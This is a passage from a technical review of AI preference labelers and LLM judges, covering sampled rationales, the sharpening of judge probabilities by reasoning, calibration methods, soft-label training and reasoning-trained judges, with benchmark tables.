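A closer parallel is *Rating Roulette* (2025), which compared the majority vote of three runs with single runs and with a run without sampling. The vote matched human judgments better than a single run did on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat the best of the three runs. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy, the opposite of Google's result, so greedy decoding is not the best choice for every judge. The difference may be partly because DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer reasoning than PaLM 2, which wrote only a few short sentences.

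### How the rationales go wrong

One of Google's examples shows how a sampled rationale can reverse a label. Someone adopted kittens with the parasite Giardia and wants the adoption agency to refund the fee. Summary 1 includes the Giardia diagnosis, made two days after the adoption, and the agency's refusal to pay vet bills. Summary 2 mentions only a parasite and the hope of getting money back.

The greedy rationale favors Summary 1 for its coherence and coverage. In the rationale sampled at temperature 1, the labeler chooses Summary 2 because "it includes the information that the cats were diagnosed with Giardia", but only Summary 1 includes that information.

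Lee and colleagues call the Giardia detail a hallucination, meaning the post doesn't support it. If they are right, the greedy rationale contains an error too, because it describes Summary 1 as accurate. The greedy rationale for the post about the long-distance girlfriend was also wrong, because it criticized a summary for a claim that wasn't in it.

With a solved example in the prompt, the labeler avoided that mistake but made a different one. It cited Summary 1's failure to mention that the girlfriend hasn't started college as a reason for lower scores on accuracy, coverage and overall quality. An omission is a fair criticism of coverage, but counting it against accuracy as well penalizes the same fault more than once.

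### Anthropic's gain and Google's loss

Bai and colleagues had reported a small improvement from averaging five rationales. Their test differed from Google's in several ways:

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 438, mostly written to test judgments of harm | 2,851 pairs of Reddit summaries |
| Correct answer | Chosen by Anthropic's researchers | Chosen by a hired annotator |
| Rationales averaged | 5 | 4 or 16 in each order |
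| Baseline | One rationale | One greedy rationale in each order |
| Effect of averaging | "Small boost" | Loss of 1.8 to 5.2 points with 16 |

The two results can both be right, and the difference in baselines may matter most. Bai and colleagues don't give a temperature for their test. If they sampled the single rationale at the same temperature as the five, they measured the effect of averaging alone, while Google measured averaging and a higher temperature together. Google's baseline also combined two rationales, one for each order of the responses, which left less for further averaging to improve. Anthropic's improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

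Averaging might help most by improving the probabilities on which the preference model trains, but neither test covers this. For example, suppose a greedy labeler gives 0.98 to every choice and matches 78% of human labels, while an averaging labeler gives 0.73 to every choice and matches 72.8%. Measured by the average of −log(probability given to the human's choice), the greedy labels have a loss of 0.88 and the averaged labels 0.59, so the averaged labels would be better soft labels despite matching fewer human choices. The actual difference would be smaller because Google's labels are less extreme than 0.98 on pairs where the order changes the choice, and Google didn't measure it.

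### Two summarizers from two prompts

To test whether higher label alignment leads to a better policy, Lee and colleagues trained two summarizers that differed only in the labeling prompt. The Base policy learned from labels with 76.1% alignment, made with the short preamble, no examples and no reasoning. The Detailed policy learned from labels with 78.0% alignment, made with the long preamble and reasoning. Human raters then compared the two policies' summaries.

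Raters preferred the Detailed policy's summary 59% of the time, a statistically significant difference from 50%. Because raters tend to favor longer summaries, Google also estimated the preference rate for summaries of equal length. It fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred summary from the ratio of the two lengths, then used the prediction at a ratio of 1. This lowered the Detailed policy's share to 55%. Lee and colleagues caution that the correction is imperfect because it depends on how well the regression captures the effect of length on preferences.

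Comparisons with the starting model support the lower figure. Raters preferred the Base policy to the starting model 63% of the time and the Detailed policy 67% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the odds gives the expected result of a direct comparison:

(0.67 / 0.33) / (0.63 / 0.37) = 1.19

Odds of 1.19 to 1 correspond to 54%. The length-corrected win rates, 59% and 63%, also give 54%. The Detailed policy's advantage is therefore probably modest, and smaller than the 59% suggests.

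Even this advantage may not come from reasoning, because the preamble changed too, and the long preamble alone had brought 1.3 of the 1.9 points of extra alignment. The Detailed policy might have done just as well if trained on direct labels with the same preamble. Separating the effects would take two more policies, one trained on labels from the long preamble without reasoning and one trained on labels from the short preamble with reasoning.

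Chance in training also affects the result. To choose the final version of each policy, Google took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their summaries with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples. A different choice of checkpoint could have moved the result by a few points. The significance test accounts for variation in the raters' choices but not for variation from training and checkpoint selection. Lee and colleagues call the study limited and conclude only that small gains in alignment "may lead to noticeable improvements" in the policy.

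### The less accurate preference model gave the better policy

The order reversed when Google trained preference models on the labels, the step before training the policy. The preference model trained on the Base labels agreed with 77.9% of held-out human choices, while the one trained on the Detailed labels agreed with 74.2%. Google started the Detailed preference model from a model already trained to summarize. Starting from the plain pretrained model instead gave 73.0%, so a difference in starting point is unlikely to explain the whole 3.7-point gap.

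Google's other summarizers also show little connection between this accuracy and how well the final policy performed. Where the table has two figures, Google ran two separate evaluations comparing policies trained on that kind of label with the starting model.

| Source of the labels | Preference model accuracy | Policy preferred to starting model | After length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |
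| PaLM 2 L, Base, direct | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, Detailed, reasoned | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

After length correction, the policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest labeler, did as well against the starting model as the Base policy did, although its preference model was 11.5 points less accurate. The repeated evaluations differ by four to six points after correction, as much as most of the differences between policies, so 59% and 63% are hard to tell apart.

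Other researchers have also found only a loose connection between a preference model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. In synthetic experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, and preference models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models came from moderately accurate preference models rather than the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several such findings as evidence that accuracy alone doesn't measure how well a preference model trains a policy.

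### Possible reasons for the reversal

Lee and colleagues don't explain why the less accurate preference model gave the better policy. The following explanations are conjectures.

The errors may have been in judging summaries that the policy rarely writes. Other models wrote the summaries in the held-out pairs, which come from OpenAI's dataset, so a preference model could misjudge many of those summaries and still judge the policy's own well. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a simplified policy, wrong rewards for improbable responses have almost no effect on training.

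Shang and colleagues also show that some errors can help. A policy computes each response's probability from a number called its logit, and a higher logit relative to the others means a higher probability. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues consider, training changes a response's logit at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. Suppose a policy writes a bland summary half the time, an excellent one 5% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and that their true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The average is 0.30. The bland summary's rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the excellent one's is only 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so training at first favors the bland summary. If the preference model wrongly gives the bland summary 0.1, the average falls to 0.10. The bland summary's rate is then zero and the excellent one's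 rises to 0.045.

A preference model with this error would rank the three summaries correctly. A larger error that put the bland summary below the poor one would lower the model's accuracy but could speed up training. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that account for the harm of each error. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

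The two preference models may also have differed in the size of their score gaps. Google's objective gives the reward a weight of 0.95 and the penalty for moving away from the starting model a weight of 0.05. In the idealized solution, a score gap of d multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(19d), so a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 6.7 and a gap of 0.2 by 45. If labels made after reasoning were closer to 0 or 1, they could have produced wider gaps and moved the policy further from the starting model in the same number of training steps. Part of the Detailed policy's lead would then come from wider gaps rather than better judgments. Google could check this by rescaling both preference models' scores to the same spread before reinforcement learning.

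Whichever explanation is right, agreement with human labels is too indirect a measure to settle small differences between labeling methods. In Google's prompt comparisons, reasoning changed labeler alignment by between −2.4 and +1.4 points. A change of that size can't predict whether the trained policy will be better, since the preference model that scored 3.7 points higher produced the worse policy. Agreement is still useful for catching a labeler that performs close to chance. To choose between two good labelers, developers would need to train several policies on each one's labels and have people compare the policies' responses at equal length.

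## How reasoning narrows a judge's probabilities, and alternatives to clamping

Anthropic reported in 2022 that its labeler's probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 after it wrote a rationale, but it published no measurements and had used different models for direct and reasoned labels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning narrowed the probabilities in every case measured, but it made the verdicts less accurate on some tasks and more accurate on others. Clamping is one of several ways to handle the narrowing, and most of the others keep more information about close calls.

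### Four judges and three tasks

A judge is a model that evaluates responses, whether or not its verdicts serve as training labels. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three much smaller models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which specializes in evaluation. Each judge gave its verdict either immediately or after writing a brief explanation with greedy decoding.

The team used two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses with a known better one, divided into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. From MT-Bench the team kept the 1,132 comparisons, out of 1,814, on which the human judges were unanimous. The judges did three tasks:

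- pointwise scoring, where the judge sees one response at a time and scores it from 1 to 9;
- pairwise scoring, where it sees both responses and scores each from 1 to 9;
- pairwise ranking, where it sees both and only names the better one.

Anthropic and Google gave their labelers the ranking task.

### The most likely verdict and the mean

A judge's output can be read as either its most likely verdict (the mode) or the mean of all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a polite refusal a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and a curt refusal a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Both modes are 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

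The mean was more accurate than the mode (the most likely score) in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task, benchmark section, and whether the judge reasoned first. Its advantage came largely from pairs where the modes tied, which counted as half right. When Llama scored RewardBench responses one at a time without reasoning, the modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 69% of those. This added 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points of accuracy, which is nearly the whole gap between the mean's 79.3% and the mode's 72.2%.

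### When reasoning helped and when it hurt

With the mean, judges without reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 scoring cases, split evenly between pointwise and pairwise scoring. In pairwise ranking, reasoning helped every judge except GPT-4o on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Judge | Pointwise scoring, direct | Pointwise scoring, reasoned | Ranking, direct | Ranking, reasoned |
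|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 69.7 |

Wang and colleagues think that ranking two responses in one step requires a more capable judge, so writing out a comparison first helps small judges more than it hurts them. Prometheus's results support this, since its direct rankings were no better than guessing on RewardBench and much worse on MT-Bench, at 33.4%. But improving on rankings that poor shows little about how reasoning affects a competent labeler.

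On the safety pairs, which most resemble Anthropic's harmlessness labels, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's ranking accuracy from 90.8% to 88.5% but raised Llama's from 72.7% to 78.1%.

### The evidence for sharpening

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller judges' losses in pointwise scoring to sharpening, in which a judge loses its initial uncertainty once it commits to one rationale.

They measured the standard deviation of the verdicts for GPT-4o and Llama, and it was smaller with reasoning on all three tasks and both benchmarks. For a choice between two responses with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The table converts the averages for the ranking task into the probability that would produce them if every pair had the same spread:

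| Judge and benchmark | Spread, direct | Spread, reasoned | Equivalent probability, direct | Equivalent probability, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.996 | above 0.9999 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 | 0.987 | 0.9999 |
| Llama, RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Llama, MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, dropping the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the verdict was the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. This difference is further evidence of sharpening, because the mode ignores the spread of the distribution and so loses little information when the spread shrinks.

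Sharpening doesn't always make verdicts worse. Llama's rankings became both more confident and more accurate after reasoning, and the mean squared error of its probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.214 to 0.187. But the squared error for GPT-4o's rankings was always lowest without reasoning. Reasoning removes information about how close the decision was, so it improves the label only if it corrects enough mistakes to make up for that loss.

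The study adds to Anthropic's 2022 observation with evidence that a rationale narrows the probabilities even when the model stays the same. It also suggests that Anthropic's switch to an RLHF model mattered, because GPT-4o, which is trained for chat, was already very confident when it ranked responses directly. Dropping the rationale would therefore not necessarily have given Anthropic useful soft labels. Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations and one reasoning prompt per task, but longer reasoning may not help. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, and *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites a similar result by Mei and colleagues.

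### Averaging several rationales

Sharpening comes from relying on one rationale, so an obvious remedy is to sample several and average their probabilities. If four rationales for the yoghurt pair give the frank response a probability of 0.98 and a fifth gives it 0.03, the average is 0.79. Clamping one of the first four would give 0.6 whether or not the fifth agreed, and clamping the fifth would give 0.4. The average favors the frank response more strongly than either clamped label, but less strongly than if all five rationales agreed.

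Five rationales give only a rough estimate. If 80% of the labeler's possible rationales favor the frank response, all five will favor it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the label will still be 0.98. Even this estimate requires five times as many rationales as Anthropic's labeler wrote.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared this method with several others. Their target was the share of a population that prefers each response, so a pair that splits opinion evenly should get 0.5. To simulate the population, they had Gemini-2.5-Flash vote ten times on each of 1,000 comparisons, each time in the role of a randomly chosen persona. The table gives the expected calibration error for two small judges, along with the main cost of each method:

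| Method | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 | One reading |
| Vote of 10 rationales | 0.140 | 0.217 | 10 rationales |
| Vote of 30 rationales | 0.137 | 0.208 | 30 rationales |
| Stated probability, no reasoning | 0.118 | 0.185 | A few tokens |
| Stated probability after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 | One rationale |
| Answer-token probabilities, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.153 | Labels to fit one number |
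| Trained with reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 0.102 | 50,000 labels and fine-tuning |

Increasing the number of rationales from 10 to 30 barely reduced the error. If this judge nearly always reaches the same verdict, adding rationales can't show that the population is split. The test has no result for a single rationale, so it doesn't show how much the first ten helped.

### Asking the judge for a probability

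A judge can also write its probability as a number, such as "0.7", after its rationale. This takes only a few more tokens than naming a winner. In Li and colleagues' test, reasoning before stating the number reduced calibration error on both models, from 0.118 to 0.087 on Gemma and from 0.185 to 0.169 on Qwen. It also slightly raised agreement with the majority.

The apparent conflict with the sharpening result may arise because the two methods measure different things. A rationale that ends in "(A) is slightly better" makes the token for (A) almost certain to come next, because that token has to name a winner. A stated probability can also show how small the preference is. A labeler could therefore write 0.6 for two similar refusals and 0.95 for the yoghurt pair, even if both rationales end in a clear choice. This explanation is inferred from how the two methods work, and Li and colleagues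 didn't test it.

Reasoning also made stated probabilities less dependent on the order of the responses. Gemma favored the same response in both orders 81% of the time with reasoning and 73% without it, while Qwen did so 64% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Wang and colleagues, who read the verdict tokens instead of stated probabilities, found that reasoning made severe position bias more common. Together, these results suggest that the effect of reasoning on position bias depends on how the judge expresses its verdict. Google had measured position bias only with reasoning, so its results can't show whether reasoning changes it.

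Stated probabilities still need checking. Qwen's error of 0.169 is large, and much of the research reviewed in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* finds that models are overconfident when they express uncertainty in words or numbers.

### Training the judge to match the spread of opinion

Li and colleagues also trained judges to state better probabilities. With supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, and taught the judge to write the share of votes. With reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. The best reward was

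1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability the judge writes and y is 1 or 0, depending on the vote. A single vote contains no information about how divided people are, but the reward still teaches the judge to report it. If a share q of people would vote 1, the average reward is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the average is highest at p = q. For q = 0.7, a judge that writes 0.7 gets 0.79 on average, and one that writes 0.98 gets 0.71.

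This method gave the most accurate judges of those compared. On Gemma, agreement with the majority was 87.1%, compared with 80.7% for answer-token probabilities. The method had the lowest calibration error on Qwen, but rescaling the answer-token probabilities did slightly better on Gemma. For judges trained on vote shares, adding a rationale raised calibration error from 0.097 to 0.111 on Gemma but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on Qwen.

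The judges learned from the opinions of simulated people, and real people's opinions may be split differently. Li and colleagues checked the judges against about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This check tests the judge's choices against human data, but not its probabilities.

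### Calibrating on a small set of human labels

The cheapest remedy leaves the judge as it is and corrects its probabilities afterwards. The rescaling in Li and colleagues' test, called temperature scaling, fits one number on a set of labeled comparisons. Platt scaling fits two, a and b, and replaces a probability p with

s(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where s is the logistic function. Suppose a labeler gives 0.98 to its choices, and human labels for 100 comparisons show that it is right 80% of the time. With b = 0, so that swapping the responses simply swaps their probabilities, a value of 0.356 for a turns 0.98 into 0.80. It also turns 0.90 into 0.69 and 0.999 into 0.92, where clamping would make all three 0.6. At Google's estimate of 67 cents per human label, the 100 labels would cost $67.

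In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied such a correction to a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model, which gave the probability that each step of a math solution was correct. Fitting the correction on 100 human-labeled solutions reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.211 to 0.015. The squared error also fell, from 0.122 to 0.058, so the probabilities became more useful as well as better calibrated.

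A correction fitted on one kind of task may fail on another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction for the same judge on math answers and applied it to instruction following, the judge's calibration error rose from 0.199 to 0.300. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists joint calibration across tasks as an open problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the same preference model score can mean different quality for code and for creative writing. A developer would therefore need at least one set of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

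Such corrections also cannot distinguish between pairs that received the same probability. *Beyond Ranking* (2026), which calibrates judgments of search results, notes that a Platt correction leaves their ranking unchanged. If a labeler gives 0.98 both to the yoghurt pair and to a choice between two similar refusals, the corrected labels will also be identical. Those labels may be right on average, but only extra information, such as more rationales or a stated probability, can show which choice was closer.

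### Training on soft labels

Preference models usually learn from soft labels through the cross-entropy loss, which reduces the gap between two responses' scores when it exceeds the value that fits the label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the preference model and trains the policy directly on the labels. It scores each response by its probability under the policy relative to the starting model. Conservative DPO, a variant, uses soft labels in the same cross-entropy loss.

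*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss. With d for the score gap and p for the label of the preferred response, it is

−log s((2p − 1) · d)

In the geometric loss, a label of 0.5 makes the factor 2p − 1 zero, so a tie has no effect on training. A label of 0.6 makes the factor 0.2, so the loss widens the score gap more weakly but never narrows it. At a score gap of 3, the usual loss with a label of 0.6 narrows the gap with a slope of 0.35, while the geometric loss still widens it with a slope of 0.07.

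The experiments used PaLM 2 L to label pairs without rationales, averaging over both orders, and trained the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat one written by PaLM 2 L:

| Task | Hard labels | Soft labels, cross-entropy | Soft labels, geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
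| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Soft labels beat hard ones on every task with the geometric loss, but on only one of four with cross-entropy. On the planning task, the policy trained with cross-entropy was the best of the three at predicting preference labels, yet it generated worse plans. The paper attributes this to the policies always generating their most likely response, which can be a mediocre one when a policy fits the label probabilities closely. Anthropic and Google trained a separate preference model first, so the result may not apply to their methods. PaLM 2 L was also both the labeler and the evaluator, which could favor policies that learned its particular preferences.

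### Do better-calibrated labels give better policies?

The DPO experiments compare soft labels with hard ones made from the same probabilities, so they don't compare well-calibrated labels with badly calibrated ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to that comparison, though they used rewards for correct math answers instead of preference labels. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against two judges based on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One was their company's decision model, which has a specially trained output layer, and the other was the ordinary model. Neither judge wrote a rationale, and the researchers calibrated both on the same 1,024 labels.

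On the answers that the policy wrote during training, the decision model had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The policy trained with the decision model solved 76.8% of 500 math problems, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary judge and 72.2% before training. The 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies has a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.1. Because they did only one training run per judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge produces the better policy.

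Their training method may have limited how much the choice of judge could affect the results. It compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In 57% of these groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful guidance. The decision model was also slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so even a clear win for it would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

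## Whether judges trained to reason choose more accurately

Anthropic and Google only prompted their AI labelers to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason, some for general use and some specifically for judging. Reasoning makes these models much more accurate judges when the better response depends on correct math or code, or on a difference that is easy to miss. It improves their judgments about harm far less, and a written list of criteria usually helps more with those.

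### How training changes the rationale

Prompting alone gives a developer little control over which rationales a labeler writes. Training can make the labeler more likely to write rationales that lead to correct choices.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier, a judge of math solutions, to check a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the solution's score. In one problem, Tim subscribes to Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The proposed solution charges him $8 for the two together instead of $16. An ordinary verifier, which outputs a score without writing anything, gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier identified the missing $8 and gave the solution 0.0015, averaged over several rationales.

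The verifier was trained to imitate rationales that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote while looking at a correct solution. The team kept only the rationales that reached the right verdict. This filter works badly when the rationales are written without a correct solution, because a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. If 40 of 100 rationales are sound and always reach the right verdict, and the other 60 are guesses, the filter keeps all 40 sound rationales and about 30 guesses. Preference labels are open to the same problem, since they also have two possible answers and usually no reference solution. For example, a rationale that picks the better response because it is longer would pass the filter.

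Reinforcement learning can train a judge to reason without example rationales to imitate. The judge writes several rationales and verdicts for the same comparison. Each is scored, for example on whether the verdict matches a known label, and training reinforces those that score above average. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument, but sound arguments are rewarded more often.

Zhang and colleagues found that their trained verifiers, with at most 9 billion parameters, beat the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro when it was only prompted to reason. Averaging two rationales was enough to beat a single greedy one, whereas averaging had made Google's prompted labeler worse. But the trained verifiers had practiced the task as well as the reasoning. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary verifier that also trained on grade-school math. The table shows how often each kind of verifier picked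 a correct solution from a set of candidates for exam questions:

| Subject | Ordinary verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Reasoning helped more on the harder subjects, though even there by only about three points.

### Where thinking improves accuracy

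Most recent judges that reason are general models with a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on the RewardBench pairs with this mode on and off. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the prompt was the same in both modes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

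| Model and mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, direct | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B, direct | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B, direct | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

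Thinking raised the average by about 10 points at every model size. It took 1.8 times the computation of a direct answer for the two larger models and 2.2 times for the smallest. Seven solved examples in the prompt raised the 4B model's average by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Chat Hard and Reasoning account for nearly nine-tenths of the 4B model's gain. The Reasoning pairs involve math and code, where a judge can work out the answer and see which response matches it. Google tested summaries and dialogue, so its gains of about one point don't contradict the 10-point gain here.

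Chat Hard contains pairs whose difference is easy to miss, and Jayarao and colleagues think that judges often rely on superficial cues when they judge such pairs directly. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied this failure in 50 judges on LLMBar-adversarial, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse response looks better. The judges' direct verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the responses.

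The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the pair. The probe was right 84.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter response is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

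A judge can therefore contain information about which response is better and still choose the worse one. Reasoning might help the judge use that information in its verdict. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares direct verdicts with probes rather than with reasoned verdicts, and the probes needed human labels to find the information.

On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with checkable answers, the probe was about as accurate as the verdicts (54.8% and 54.5%), possibly because the models hadn't yet worked out which answer was right. Reasoning could still help with such questions, because a judge that solves the problem in writing produces information it didn't have before.

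### Do weaker judges gain more?

Wang and colleagues suggested that small judges benefit from writing out a comparison they can't make in one step. The Qwen results only partly support this. On Chat, the gain shrinks from 19 points for the smallest model to 1 for the largest, which was already right 95% of the time. On Chat Hard, the gain grows from 2 points for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. The 0.6B model makes many mistakes there, but its reasoning is too weak to correct most of them.

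In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what larger judges lose when they don't explain their verdicts. They first had 13 models explain each verdict, then told them to give only the verdict. For each of 650 questions, the judges compared every pair of six responses in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the responses are closer in quality, like the pairs from a single model that Anthropic labeled.

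A verdict counts as inconsistent if it doesn't reverse when the two responses swap places. Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs for some of them:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
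|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while some top models do as well or better without it. Some results don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved by 8.5 points without explanations. Qwen3-4B hardly changed without them, while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse.

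A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent, and so is one that calls every pair a tie. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlates strongly with errors on another benchmark (0.89), but a judge that becomes more consistent without explanations hasn't necessarily become more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned internally even when the prompt ruled out a visible explanation.

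The same test includes JudgeLRM, a pair of judges trained through reinforcement learning to reason about comparisons. Only the larger one became more consistent. On the hard set, the 7-billion-parameter version was inconsistent on 64.3% of pairs, down from 81.5% for its starting model, while the 3-billion version rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues suspect that both learned biases from their training data and that the larger one could reason well enough to overcome them. M-Prometheus, a judge fine-tuned from the same starting models, was inconsistent less often at both sizes, with 52.8% and 49.0%.

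Developers can also set how much reasoning models reason. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and low reasoning effort changed it by 0.1 points compared with the default.

Extra reasoning could do little to help on this task because each judge received the verified answer along with the question and mainly had to check whether two answers matched. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and all 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers. Where at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, so the test can't detect a mistake that nearly all the judges shared. On the 47 most disputed answers, changing the reasoning effort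 reversed 13.5% of the verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. The models still did some reasoning at low effort, so the result doesn't show that they could judge equally well with none.

### Judgments of harm

The smallest gains in the Qwen test were on safety pairs, where thinking added 0.3 points for the 0.6B model, 0.1 for the 1.7B model and 3.5 for the 4B model. Jayarao and colleagues also gave the models a rubric, a written list of criteria, without turning thinking on. The safety rubrics describe what a good refusal contains. They penalize responses that hedge or amplify harmful content, as well as those that refuse a safe request. The table compares how much the rubric and thinking each changed accuracy, in points:

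| | Safety, 1.7B | Safety, 4B | Reasoning, 1.7B | Reasoning, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, no thinking | +12.9 | +11.2 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| Thinking, no rubric | +0.1 | +3.5 | +21.1 | +19.0 |

When a judge compares math or code solutions, the standard is clear (the correct one should win), and the hard part is finding out which one is correct. For safety, the hard part seems to be identifying the standard. A judge can't work out how a benchmark's creators treat pranks by reasoning at length about whether hot sauce in a flatmate's yoghurt is a harmless one, but a rubric can state the rule in one line.

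Seven solved examples had a similar effect, raising the 4B model's safety accuracy to 91.7%, compared with 87.7% with thinking. Google's harmlessness labels had also improved with examples but not with reasoning. But the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's safety accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, although Jayarao and colleagues describe the advantage of rubrics over thinking as consistent across sizes. They also don't report combining a rubric with thinking in their main results, though the combination might help a judge apply a detailed standard to an unusual case.

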